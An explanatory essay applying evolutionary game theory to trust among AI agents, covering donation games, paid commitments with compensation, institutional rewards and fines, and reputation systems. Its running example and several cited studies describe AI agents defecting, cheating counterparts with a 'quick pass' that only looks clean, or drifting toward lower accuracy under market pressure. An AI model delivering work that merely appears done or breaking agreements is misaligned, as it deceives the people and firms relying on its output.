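# Paid Commitment and Reputation as Foundations for Cooperation Among AI Agents

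## The problem of trusting an unknown agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person or a firm, choosing its own steps and calling on other software. Some agents now spend money. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes research agents that decide they need another dataset, and agents that buy market data from one another. The parties to such a purchase are often strangers, since there are so many agents. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 agent identities in public registries in August 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, ask how an agent can tell whether an unknown counterpart is trustworthy. Evolutionary game theory offers two answers: a costly agreement made before the deal, with compensation if somebody breaks it, and a reputation that later partners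 can look up.

### A deal between strangers

Suppose a retailer's agent needs someone to clean a customer file by merging duplicates, correcting addresses and filling in missing fields. It finds an agent it has never dealt with that offers this service. Careful work costs the seller 1 unit in computing time and is worth 4 to the buyer. The seller could also run a quick pass that costs almost nothing and returns a file that only looks clean. The buyer would find out weeks later, when parcels start coming back.

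The buyer can cheat too, by canceling its payment before the seller redeems it. It pays in spare computing credits, which are worth 1 to the buyer and 4 to the seller. Each side has to act before it knows what the other has done.

This is a donation game. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c; here b = 4 and c = 1. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The table shows the payoffs, with the buyer's first.

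| | Seller cleans carefully | Seller does a quick pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer honours the credits** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Buyer cancels the credits** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the seller works carefully, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 4 by cancelling. If the seller skimps, the buyer gets −1 by paying and 0 by cancelling. Cancelling is therefore better by 1 whatever the seller does, and the seller has the same incentive to skimp. Both defect and get 0, although each would get 3 if the buyer paid and the seller worked carefully. Game theorists call defection the dominant action here, and they call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. A promise beforehand changes nothing if breaking it has no penalty. More capable agents do not avoid the problem either. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot games of this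 kind.

A cash sale is less symmetrical, because a unit of money is worth about as much to the seller as to the buyer, but cooperation still fails. At a price of 2, an honest deal leaves the buyer with a gain of 2 and the seller with a gain of 1. If the buyer pays in advance, only the seller can cheat, and it does better by keeping the 2 and skipping the work. A buyer that foresees this will not hire, and both get 0. If the buyer pays only after seeing the quality, the buyer is tempted to cheat instead, because it already has the clean file and no reason to pay for it. The donation game treats the two sides alike, so one table serves for both, which makes it a convenient base for the theory of cooperation.

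### Two ways to change the payoffs

The most familiar remedy is to deal with the same partner repeatedly. A seller that skimps on one deal can expect the buyer to retaliate in the next. Biologists call this kind of cooperation direct reciprocity. It is of little use to agents that meet only once.

A paid commitment works within a single deal, even if the two parties never meet again and nobody else hears what happened. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), one player proposes an agreement before the game and pays a cost ε to arrange it. A partner that declines does not get to play, and one that accepts and then defects owes compensation δ. With δ = 2, a seller that skimps on a paying buyer ends up with 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by doing the work, and the cheated buyer ends up with −1 + 2 = 1 instead of a loss. The agreement does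 require someone who can establish that the work was bad, and money within reach to pay the compensation. The arrangement cost also has to be small relative to the deal, which is a real constraint for software because its payments can be tiny. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million machine payments on one network over thirty days, totaling about 639,000 dollars, or about five cents each on average.

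With reputation, a seller that skimps still gets 4 instead of 3 from this buyer, as in the table above, but the buyer reports what happened. Later partners consult the record, and the seller loses 3 for every honest deal they refuse because of it. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known to have behaved well towards others. Such a system needs what *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls an action rule, which tells players how to treat a partner with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, which turns each action into a new reputation. It can support cooperation between agents that expect never to meet again, but only if the record is accurate and reaches the next partner. The seller also has to want further deals, since an agent about to stop trading under its present name has little to lose.

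### Strategies that spread by copying

Whether either remedy keeps working depends on what happens when many agents trade and the unsuccessful ones change strategy or disappear. Classical game theory studies what fully rational players would do. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in the 1970s, does not require rationality. It models a population in which each member follows a strategy, and the strategies that earn more against the current mix spread. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes a genetic reading, in which successful individuals leave more offspring, from a cultural reading, in which others imitate them. Imitation takes hardly any reasoning beyond noticing who is doing well.

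The replicator equation describes the process in a very large population. If x is the share of players who use a strategy, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄),

where π is what the strategy earns and π̄ is the average over the whole population. In the donation game, a cooperator meets another cooperator with chance x, so it earns 4x − 1 on average. A defector earns 4x. The population average is 3x, and the cooperators' share therefore changes at the rate −x(1 − x), which is negative for any mixture. If 90 per cent cooperate at the start, half do after 2.2 units of time and only 10 per cent after 4.4. The average payoff falls from 2.7 to 0.3 over the same period. Everyone has copied whoever was doing better, and everyone has become poorer. This is the sense in which natural selection opposes cooperation unless some mechanism supports it, the starting point of *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies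 in the repeated donation game*.

With a mechanism in place, the outcome can depend on the starting mix of the population. For example, a "checker" spends 0.5 on looking into each prospective partner, trades honestly with other checkers and turns everybody else away. If its checks are always right, two checkers earn 2.5 each, while a checker that meets a defector loses 0.5 and the defector gets nothing. Checkers earn more than defectors when they make up more than a sixth of the population and less below that share, so the market can settle into either honest trade or defection.

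Theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it earns more than its rival when the population is split evenly between the two. In such a population, the checkers average 1 and the defectors 0, so checking is risk-dominant. If a check cost 2, the checkers would average −0.5 and defection would be risk-dominant instead.

Real populations are finite, and chance plays a part in them. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy used by a single newcomer eventually takes over the whole population. For a newcomer that earns exactly what the others earn, this is 1/N in a population of N, or 1 per cent among 100 traders. For other newcomers it depends on how copying works. A common rule lets a trader compare itself with another at random and copy it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sg)), where g is how much more the other one earns and s is how strongly earnings influence the choice. Write γ₁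 for the chance that the strategy loses a user divided by the chance that it gains one when it has one user, γ₂ for the same ratio when it has two, and so on. The fixation probability is then

1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

with N terms in the denominator.

For 100 traders and s = 0.1, the values that Han and colleagues use, the formula gives a lone cooperator about three chances in a million of taking over a market of defectors, and a lone defector about one chance in ten of taking over a market of cooperators. With checking at a cost of 0.5, a lone checker has about a 1.7 per cent chance of taking over a market of defectors, above the 1 per cent expected under neutral drift, and a lone defector has about one chance in a million of taking over a market of checkers. In large populations, the strategy with the better chance of invading the other is always the risk-dominant one, so comparing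 two sums can replace the longer calculation.

### How well the theory fits a market for agents

Agents do not reproduce, but users can switch to language models that perform better, and Tewolde and colleagues model a society of such users with replicator dynamics. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) equates the strength of selection in a market, s in the rule above, with how quickly agents learn from successful peers, users adopt or discard agents, and developers replace them.

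*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with 512 users. Each user chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good, and users tended to copy the set-ups of peers who earned more. One of the games was a public goods game, which is similar to the donation game but designed for larger groups. Players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared by everyone. In groups of 64, selfish instructions became dominant and the players' total earnings fell to 4 per cent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, the figure was 65 per cent. Cooperation does better in small groups because some of them happen to consist only of cooperators, who then earn a lot.

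Selection of this kind does not require cunning agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. New agents with reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token, the unit of text a model produces, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although the market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. In a control without payments, accuracy drifted upwards, so the rewording cannot explain the fall.

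The agents in this experiment did not trade with one another, and the result comes from a single model on a single task, but it is directly relevant to the data-cleaning deal. If buyers cannot see quality when they pay, careful sellers receive the same price as careless ones but spend more on computing. The quick pass can therefore become common in the market even if no seller decides to cheat.

The analogy is looser in other respects. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits brand loyalty, switching costs and every preference apart from payoff. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models change frequently, but also that no model dominates across all uses and that most firms concentrate on a single one. Users also cannot easily take their accumulated history to another provider. Such ties seem to delay switching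 more than they prevent it. According to figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, processed roughly 80 per cent of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories processed 23 per cent. Switching is relatively easy on that marketplace, so these figures probably overstate how fast an ordinary firm would move.

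The equations also assume that an imitator acquires the strategy itself, whereas a user who switches acquires a product and usually cannot inspect the strategy inside it. The replicator equation can only change how common existing strategies are, but developers keep releasing new ones. The theory is therefore better at showing which behaviour a market rewards than at predicting how soon that behaviour will prevail.

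### Who or what bears the name

If the customer file comes back badly cleaned and the buyer wants to warn others, it has to decide whom or what to name. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for rating the people and agents that contribute to open-source software, separates four candidates. The model family is the broad line of models, such as Claude. The deployed version is the particular release doing the work, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent software, often called a wrapper, supplies the instructions and tools that make a general model into a data cleaner. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and can be held accountable for it.

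A warning misleads when it is attached to the wrong entity. Kalu and colleagues mention that a trustworthy operator can be blamed for a risky wrapper that a third party wrote, and that successive versions of a fast-changing agent can share one record as though they were a single stable seller. One operator may also run many agents, and one agent may appear behind several interfaces.

The two remedies apply to different members of this list. Compensation has to come from someone who can owe money, and Gong stresses that the legal principal behind an agent remains a human or an institution. In an ordinary deal, that principal is the operator. A record of careful work is a guide to the next job only while the version and the surrounding software stay roughly the same, whoever the operator is. A buyer may therefore have good reason to trust an operator to pay for bad work, but little reason to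 expect good work from an agent the operator has just installed.

Human traders also forget, hide behind company names and change their habits, but three traits of AI agents make these problems worse. Many agents have short memories, and an agent whose software stores nothing between tasks starts each deal with no record of the last one. An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, so a thousand sellers with different names may behave the same way and belong to one owner. Developers update models frequently, so a seller that earned a good record in March may run on a different model by June.

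## How paid commitment sustains cooperation

Compensation of 2 was enough to make careful work the better choice for one seller dealing with one buyer. Cooperation is harder to sustain in an open market, because agreements cost something to arrange and some traders will leave others to pay. Han and colleagues built their 2013 model to find out when traders who pay to arrange agreements do better than those who refuse them, break them, or accept them without ever paying to arrange one.

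### Five strategies

Each player in the model follows one of five strategies. The proposer offers every partner the agreement described earlier, with arrangement cost ε and compensation δ, and cooperates if the partner accepts. When two proposers meet, only one pays the arrangement cost, so each pays ε/2 on average. The pure cooperator accepts every agreement and cooperates with everyone, but never proposes. The pure defector always defects and declines every agreement, because accepting would oblige it to pay compensation.

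The other two strategies take advantage of the proposer. A fake committer accepts the agreement and then defects. In the data-cleaning market, such a seller would sign, run the quick pass and pay up if it had to. A commitment free-rider never arranges an agreement itself. It cooperates under one that somebody else has paid for and defects when there is none. Such a seller works carefully for buyers who bring a contract and runs the quick pass for everybody else.

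The table shows what each strategy earns against a proposer, and what the proposer earns, when b = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.4 and δ = 2.

| Partner's strategy | Partner earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | b − c − ε/2 = 2.8 | b − c − ε/2 = 2.8 |
| Pure cooperator | b − c = 3 | b − c − ε = 2.6 |
| Pure defector | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | b − δ = 2 | δ − c − ε = 0.6 |
| Commitment free-rider | b − c = 3 | b − c − ε = 2.6 |

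If neither player proposes an agreement, defectors, fake committers and free-riders behave alike. They earn 0 from one another and 4 from any pure cooperator. Han and colleagues leave out players who propose an agreement and then break it, because another strategy in the model always does at least as well.

### The limits on ε and δ

The test is risk dominance, which comes down to adding up what each strategy earns against its own kind and against its rival.

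Pure defectors are the easiest rivals for proposers to beat. Proposers earn b − c − ε/2 from each other and nothing from defectors, while defectors earn nothing from either. Proposers therefore earn more than defectors whenever ε is below 2(b − c), which is 6 in the example.

Free-riders are harder to beat, because they earn more from a proposer than the proposer earns from them. Their weakness is that two free-riders never get an agreement started and so earn nothing together. Proposers do better if

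(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0,

which simplifies to ε < 2(b − c)/3. With b = 4 and c = 1, the arrangement cost has to stay below 2. No amount of compensation relaxes this limit, because free-riders honour every agreement they enter and never owe any.

Against fake committers, the condition is

(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0,

or δ > c + 3ε/4. With ε = 0.4, compensation has to exceed 1.3. The fraction 3/4 is a compromise between two situations. In a market full of proposers, a lone fake committer does worse than the others once δ exceeds c + ε/2, or 1.2. In a market full of fake committers, a lone proposer does better than the others once δ exceeds c + ε, or 1.4. The risk-dominance threshold lies halfway between them.

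Compensation only has to make cheating less profitable than proposing, since traders copy whoever earns most. Cheating can still be profitable, as it is at δ = 2, where a fake committer gains 2 from every proposer it cheats.

If a proposer collects compensation only with probability p, Han and colleagues replace δ with pδ in the condition, so a proposer who collects half the time needs δ above 2.6. An agreement with δ = 2 works under full enforcement but fails at p = 1/2, because fake committers then average 1.5 in an evenly split market while proposers average 1.2.

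### Cooperation that comes and goes

Proposers can still be replaced when both conditions are met. In a market full of proposers, a pure cooperator earns 3 while the others earn 2.8, because the cooperator never pays to arrange an agreement. If the market has 100 traders who copy one another with s = 0.1, as before, and very rarely try a new strategy at random, a lone pure cooperator has a 2.7 per cent chance of taking over. Once it has, nobody insists on agreements any more, and a lone defector of any of the three kinds has about a one in ten chance of taking over.

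Proposers can then come back, because a lone proposer has about a 4 per cent chance of taking over a market of pure defectors, 6 per cent for one of fake committers and 22 per cent for one of free-riders, all well above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Over the long run, the market consists entirely of proposers about 68 per cent of the time. Without the proposing strategy, agents would hardly ever cooperate. Han and colleagues found the same cycle in their own simulations, which use a harsher game with b = 2.

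Raising the compensation soon does little more to help. In the running example, raising δ to 4 increases the proposers' share of the time from 68 to 74 per cent, and doubling it again to 8 adds only about 2 points. By then fake committers have almost disappeared, and higher compensation has no effect on players who keep their agreements or never make any. Han and colleagues conclude that the arrangement cost, ε, is the decisive parameter. As ε approaches its limit, free-riders become more common, then pure defectors do, and beyond the limit these two strategies dominate.

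### Splitting the arrangement cost

A proposer can deal with free-riders by insisting that its partner pay half of ε. Partners who refuse do not get to play. A free-rider then has to choose between paying its share and losing the deal, and if it pays, it earns b − c − ε/2 from a proposer, exactly what the proposer earns. The comparison becomes

2(b − c − ε/2) > (b − c − ε/2) + 0,

so the limit on ε rises from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c), or from 2 to 6 in the example. The minimum compensation also falls slightly, from c + 3ε/4 to c + ε/4, because a fake committer now pays half the arrangement cost too.

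The new limit is the 2(b − c) that two traders gain between them by cooperating, so sharing the cost makes an agreement viable whenever the deal is worth more than the cost of arranging it. This matters for very small purchases. If each side stands to gain 3 cents, the arrangement can cost up to 2 cents when the proposer pays alone and up to 6 cents when both pay. When agreements are almost free, insisting on a share loses some deals because otherwise willing partners decline to pay. Han and colleagues find that proposers who pay the whole cost do slightly better in that case.

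### Agreements compared with punishment

A cheated player could instead pay to punish the cheat afterwards, without any prior arrangement. A punisher cooperates with everyone and, if its partner defects, pays ε to reduce the partner's payoff by δ. Two punishers earn b − c each. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher gets −c − ε and the defector gets b − δ. *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) shows that punishers are risk-dominant over defectors if δ > 2c + ε. With c = 1 and ε = 0.4, the fine has to exceed 2.4, compared with 1.3 for compensation.

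Compensation can be smaller than a fine partly because the victim receives it, so each unit lowers the cheat's payoff and raises the proposer's. An agreement also screens out pure defectors, who decline it, so the proposer loses nothing to them. A punisher has to be cheated before it can respond, and in a large market of defectors, a lone punisher loses 1.4 in every meeting, however large the fine. The gap is much wider when the aim is a high level of cooperation rather than risk dominance. In Han and colleagues' simulations, punishers needed a fine of about 14 to match the cooperation that commitment achieved at a cost of about 0.05.

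Punishment does better than commitment when the arrangement cost ε and the penalty δ are both large. Free-riders exploit expensive agreements, but punishers offer no agreement, so free-riders defect against them and are fined. With ε = 3, a proposer who pays the whole arrangement cost fails against free-riders at any level of compensation, while punishers succeed if the fine exceeds 5. Han and Lenaerts therefore tested a strategy that proposes an agreement some of the time and otherwise relies on punishment. Over a wide range of mixtures, it produced more cooperation than either method alone, especially when agreements were expensive and penalties substantial.

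Between strangers, agreements have a practical advantage over punishment because only those who accepted the terms have to pay compensation. A punisher needs some way to harm a partner who never consented to it, and in other models players also use this power against cooperators. When software agents accept an agreement, they can also give someone access to the money in advance, which a victim would struggle to obtain afterwards.

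### Skipping the agreement when the partner seems safe

Players can also save on arrangement costs by proposing an agreement only when it seems necessary. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, let players predict a partner's move with a confidence between 0 and 1. More confident predictions were more accurate. If the confidence exceeded a threshold, the player acted on the prediction, cooperating with an expected cooperator and defecting against an expected defector. Otherwise it proposed an agreement as usual.

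With b = 4 and c = 1, this selective proposer became the most common strategy over a wide range of thresholds and performed best at an intermediate one. With a very low threshold, it trusts poor predictions and gets exploited, and with a very high threshold, it pays for agreements it does not need. Its gain over always proposing was largest when the arrangement cost was high or compensation was too low to deter fake committers, since ordinary proposers struggle in those conditions. If the predictions were too inaccurate, however, free-riders took over.

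Prediction has no cost in the model, whereas the checker in the earlier example spent 0.5 on each partner. The model also assumes that agents have something to base a prediction on. A buyer can judge a regular supplier by past deals, but would need information from others to judge an unknown agent. Without that information, the agreement is the safer choice.

### When free-riders are useful

The 2013 model assumes that a new strategy either takes over or disappears before another one arrives, so it leaves out the possibility that two strategies coexist. Proposers and free-riders are likely to coexist, because each does well when it is rare. A lone free-rider among proposers earns 3 instead of 2.8, and a lone proposer among free-riders earns 2.6 instead of 0.

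Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that can detect such mixtures, with simulated populations of 1,000. In one-shot games, the most common outcome was a stable mixture of cooperative proposers and free-riders. Replicator dynamics puts the proposers' share at

1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2),

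or about 93 per cent in the running example. The remaining 7 per cent reduce cooperation only a little, since the only failed deals are those between two free-riders. When the researchers removed free-riders from the simulation, proposers had the market to themselves.

The result changed when proposers had to pay ε before finding out whether the partner would accept. Proposers then lose 0.4 each time they approach a pure defector, so a lone proposer among defectors earns less than they do. A mixture of proposers and free-riders kept pure defectors out, but pure defectors took over when the free-riders were removed. This is probably because free-riders earn exactly as much as defectors in a market without agreements, so their numbers can grow by chance until a proposer finds enough willing partners to recover its costs.

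The order of events is therefore part of an agreement's design. An agent avoids the less favourable version of the game if it can ask, at negligible cost, whether another agent would accept its terms, and pay for the arrangement only after a yes. The same paper reports similar results for deposit-refund schemes, in which players pay a deposit at the start and get it back if they cooperate.

### Longer relationships and honest mistakes

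So far, each agreement has covered a single deal, and nobody has defected by accident. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) relaxes both assumptions. Each agreement covered a series of donation games. After each round, another followed with probability w = 0.9, so a series lasted ten rounds on average. The players paid ε only once per agreement, which makes even an expensive arrangement easier to justify. But they sometimes defected by mistake, and the first defection triggered compensation and ended the agreement.

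Such an agreement is fragile. It lasts about 8.5 rounds on average if each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, and fewer than four if each does so in 10 per cent. The researchers compared several responses to a breakdown, including leaving, copying the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) and defecting for the rest of the series. The most successful proposers generally defected. This is surprising because tit-for-tat does well in repeated games without agreements when mistakes are rare. Cooperation was still higher than in the same game without agreements, because the prospect of losing all the remaining rounds gave both sides a strong reason to keep their word.

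Ending a profitable relationship over an accident is wasteful, so the researchers added apologies. A player that had defected could pay its partner, who would then forgive it and carry on. If a seller saves 1 by skimping and the apology costs only 0.5, it can skimp and apologise in every round and keep the difference. In the simulations, cheats of this kind took over when the apology cost less than c, and cooperation fell below the level reached without apologies. Apologies worked best when they cost more than c but less than the full compensation δ. If they cost too much, ending the agreement was again the better response.

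The exact condition against players who accept agreements and then cheat is that the apology exceed c + 3ε/4. This is the same threshold as for the compensation δ, because the apology takes its place. A contract between agents that lets a seller settle each failure with a small refund would need to meet the same condition.

Free-riders play a different role in repeated games, where the 2017 simulations produced no stable mixture of proposers and free-riders. Proposers could usually keep defectors out on their own, and free-riders made this harder. When apology payments were too small, the cheats who took over accepted agreements rather than proposing them.

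### Agreements about who does what

Players in a donation game only need to agree that both will cooperate, but the parties to many business arrangements must also agree on who gets the better role. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms choosing between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology. In one version, the high-benefit technology brings 6, the low-benefit one brings 2, and either costs 1 to adopt. If the firms choose different technologies, they earn 5 and 1 after the adoption cost. If they choose the same one, competition reduces each firm's benefit.

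If competition halves the benefit of the high technology, two firms that both adopt it earn 2 each, or 4 together. If they choose different technologies, they earn 6 together, but one earns 5 and the other only 1. Neither wants the lower payoff, so an agreement has to include a payment from the firm that earns more. A fair payment leaves each with (6 − ε)/2, where ε is the cost of arranging the agreement. Proposing such agreements is risk-dominant if ε is below 2, the firms' joint gain from coordinating, and the compensation for breaking the agreement is high enough.

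If competition is weak and each firm keeps 70 per cent of the benefit when both choose the high technology, they earn 3.2 each, or 6.4 together, compared with 6 together if they choose different technologies. An agreement to choose different technologies therefore lowers their combined earnings, and they must also pay for it. In the simulations, the average payoff was lower when firms could make commitments than when they could not. The loss was greatest when firms gave little weight to earnings in deciding whom to copy, presumably because bad agreements then took longer to disappear. This danger does not appear in the donation game, because traders without an agreement earn nothing and any deal they make is an improvement.

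The same paper extends the model to groups in which everyone has to accept before the agreement takes effect. Take five firms in a market with room for two users of the high technology. With a fair agreement each earns 2.6 before the arrangement cost, and if all five rush into the high technology each earns 0.2. Firms that refuse to join would threaten the proposers only if ε exceeded 12, but firms that accept and never propose do so at a much lower cost. Against them, the limit on ε is

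(gain per member) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

where N is the size of the group. For these five firms the limit is 2.4 divided by 2.28, or about 1.05. With N = 2 the divisor is 1.5, which reproduces the limit of 2(b − c)/3 in the donation game. With N = 20 it is 3.6. Large groups are therefore harder to organise at a member's own expense, because more people benefit from an arrangement that one of them pays for. If there is room for everybody to use the high technology, an agreement adds nothing, and proposers do not succeed at all.

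This version of the model leaves out fake committers, on the assumption that compensation is high enough to deter them. It therefore does not show how large the compensation must be to deter them in a group.

### Institutions that reward joining

An outside body, such as a marketplace operator, can enforce agreements in place of the two parties. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studied such an institution with a fixed budget m per player. Each player decides whether to join an agreement, whether to cooperate if it takes effect and whether to cooperate if it does not, which gives eight strategies. If both players join, they share the cost ε. The institution then either pays m to each player who complies or takes m from each player who does not.

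Both methods require m to be larger than c, since otherwise breaking the agreement remains profitable. They differ in how high the arrangement cost, ε, can be. Players who join and comply hold out against the others as long as ε is below 2(b − c) with fines, or 2(b − c + m) with rewards. For b = 4, c = 1 and m = 2, these limits are 6 and 10. A defector can escape a fine by not joining, whereas a reward gives the defector a reason to join. In the simulations, rewards produced more cooperation in most cases, but fines did better when both the budget and ε were small.

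Han also let the institution spend part of its budget on a bonus for joining, paid whatever the player did afterwards. This usually increased cooperation, and the best size for the bonus grew with ε. The bonus helped more when the institution used fines than when it used rewards, because fines alone don't attract anyone to join. If the bonus took too much of the budget, players joined to collect it and then defected.

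Occasional mistakes about joining an agreement helped sustain cooperation. If all agreements take effect as intended, pure cooperators, who would cooperate even without one, earn the same as players who cooperate only under an agreement, and can become more common by chance. In the 2013 model, pure cooperators let defectors spread. When mistakes sometimes prevent an agreement, defectors exploit the pure cooperators, so players who cooperate only under an agreement do better.

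The comparison somewhat favors rewards because it assumes that the institution can afford m per player under either scheme. Rewards must be paid on every honest deal, while fines require no payouts once everyone complies. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive as compliance spreads. A marketplace that had to raise the money from its users would lose part of the advantage of rewards through higher fees.

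In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) applied the same approach to the choice between technologies. The abstract reports that rewards consistently lead to more coordination than punishments, but the detailed results are more mixed. When the high technology brought a benefit of 3, rewards raised the frequency of coordination by up to 31 percentage points more than fines did, although fines were ahead by up to 11 points for some budgets. At a benefit of 6, fines did better over much of the tested range, by up to 7.5 points. Rewards worked well at a benefit of 3 even if most of the budget went on a joining bonus, but at a benefit of 6 every increase in the bonus reduced coordination under rewards. An operator therefore could not safely copy the best division of the budget from one market to another.

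### Enforcement and the recognition of a breach

All these models treat compensation as a number in a payoff table, with little explanation of what makes a cheat pay it. *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012), a forerunner of the 2013 model, lists four reasons to believe that someone will keep a commitment. The situation itself may make keeping it worthwhile, a third party may control the incentives, the person's reputation may be at stake, or emotions such as guilt may be strong enough. In the paper, δ can represent any of these, from a deposit to a bad reputation.

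The type of penalty matters because the formulas assume that the victim receives whatever the cheat loses. A damaged reputation or a fine paid to a third party hurts the cheat without helping the victim. With such penalties, the condition against fake committers becomes δ > 2c + 3ε/2, and the minimum δ in the running example doubles from 1.3 to 2.6. Compensation also requires that the cheat still have the money when the claim arrives, and some agent markets use escrow and deposits to ensure this.

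Somebody also has to recognise the breach. In the 2013 model recognition is automatic, but the buyer of a badly cleaned customer file may not notice for weeks. If the evaluator, whoever decides whether the work was done, detects a breach with probability p, the effect is the same as collecting compensation with probability p. If the evaluator catches one quick pass in ten, compensation would have to be above 13 for a job worth 4.

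Evaluators can also blame the wrong party, a possibility that the 2013 model leaves out but that is easy to add. Let f be the probability that a player who cooperated has to pay δ to its partner by mistake. Between two honest traders such errors cancel out on average. A fake committer, however, now sometimes collects from the very partner it has cheated. The condition becomes

(p − f)δ > c + 3ε/4.

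With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, compensation must exceed 1.86 instead of 1.3. If the evaluator looks at the file only on delivery, when rushed work looks as clean as careful work, p and f are equal and no compensation is large enough.

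## How reputation sustains cooperation

Reputation, unlike compensation, relies on later partners to punish an agent that cheats, so its effect depends on how many of them know about the cheating and how they respond.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a simple model of indirect reciprocity called image scoring. In each meeting, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. This is half of the donation game, like the seller's decision about the customer file without the buyer's decision about the credits. Each player's score starts at zero, rises by one point when they help, and falls by one when they refuse. Each player helps only recipients whose score reaches that player's own threshold.

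In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 meetings each per generation, so recipients almost never returned a favour to the player who had helped them. After 166 generations of selection, every player used a threshold of zero, helping anyone whose reputation score was not negative.

### How widely a record must be known

A simpler version of the model gives an exact condition. A player is good if it helped the last time it was a donor and bad if it refused. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, but they know a recipient's reputation only with probability q. When they don't know it, they assume the recipient is good.

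Suppose everybody else is a discriminator. A donor that helps pays c now and stays good until it is next a donor. The two roles are equally likely, so in a long-lived market it will be a recipient once, on average, before then. The donor it meets on that occasion knows its reputation with probability q, and only then does a refusal cost it b. Helping therefore pays if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

With b = 4 and c = 1, q has to exceed 0.25.

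A good reputation is worth less if the market may end. If another round follows with probability w, a player can expect w/(2 − w) turns as recipient before its next turn as donor, and the condition for cooperation becomes qbw/(2 − w) > c. For b = 4 and c = 1, the average number of rounds must exceed 1.7 if everyone knows every reputation (q = 1), 3 if q = 0.5 and 11 if q = 0.3.

The derivation also assumes that records contain no errors and that the share of discriminators already exceeds c(2 − w)/(bqw). With w = 0.9, this threshold is 31 per cent of the market when q = 1 and 61 per cent when q = 0.5. Below it, defectors take over.

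Word of mouth satisfies the condition on q more easily in a small market. When about ten bystanders saw each meeting, cooperative strategies in the long run made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. A market with hundreds of thousands of agents would need some way to share records.

A shared record does not have to cover every deal. Suppose all traders can read the record, but it includes only one deal in four. A seller that skimps then has a one in four chance of a bad mark, but the mark stays until the next recorded deal, which is four times as long on average. If the market lasts long enough, the expected loss is still b. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, call this incomplete observation. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of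 indirect reciprocity*, which replaces the labels good and bad with a sliding scale, likewise found that missing observations mainly affected how the population settled down and did not change the overall conclusion. The condition q > c/b therefore applies more to buyers who cannot look a seller up than to records with missing entries.

### The cost of refusing a cheat

Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a bad player lowers its own score, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund themselves point out. If qb exceeds c, a donor does best by helping everyone, including bad players, because helping protects its reputation, and if qb is below c, it does best by helping no one. Refusing only bad players is therefore never the most profitable policy, even though the system depends on it. In the simulations, players that considered only their own score cooperated less than 0.1 per cent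 of the time.

Even without errors, discriminators can decline by chance. In a market with no defectors, a player that helps everybody earns exactly what a discriminator earns, so these unconditional cooperators can spread. Once the discriminators' share falls below the threshold given above, defectors can invade. This cycle repeated endlessly in simulations with occasional mutations, but cooperation lasted much longer when the researchers left unconditional cooperators out. Pure cooperators undermine proposers in much the same way in the model of paid commitment.

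### Asking whom the action was directed at

The solution is to judge a refusal to help by the recipient's reputation. Under the standing rule, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, refusing damages a donor's reputation only if the recipient has a good reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) defines a stricter rule, stern judging, under which a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and becomes bad by refusing a good recipient or helping a bad one.

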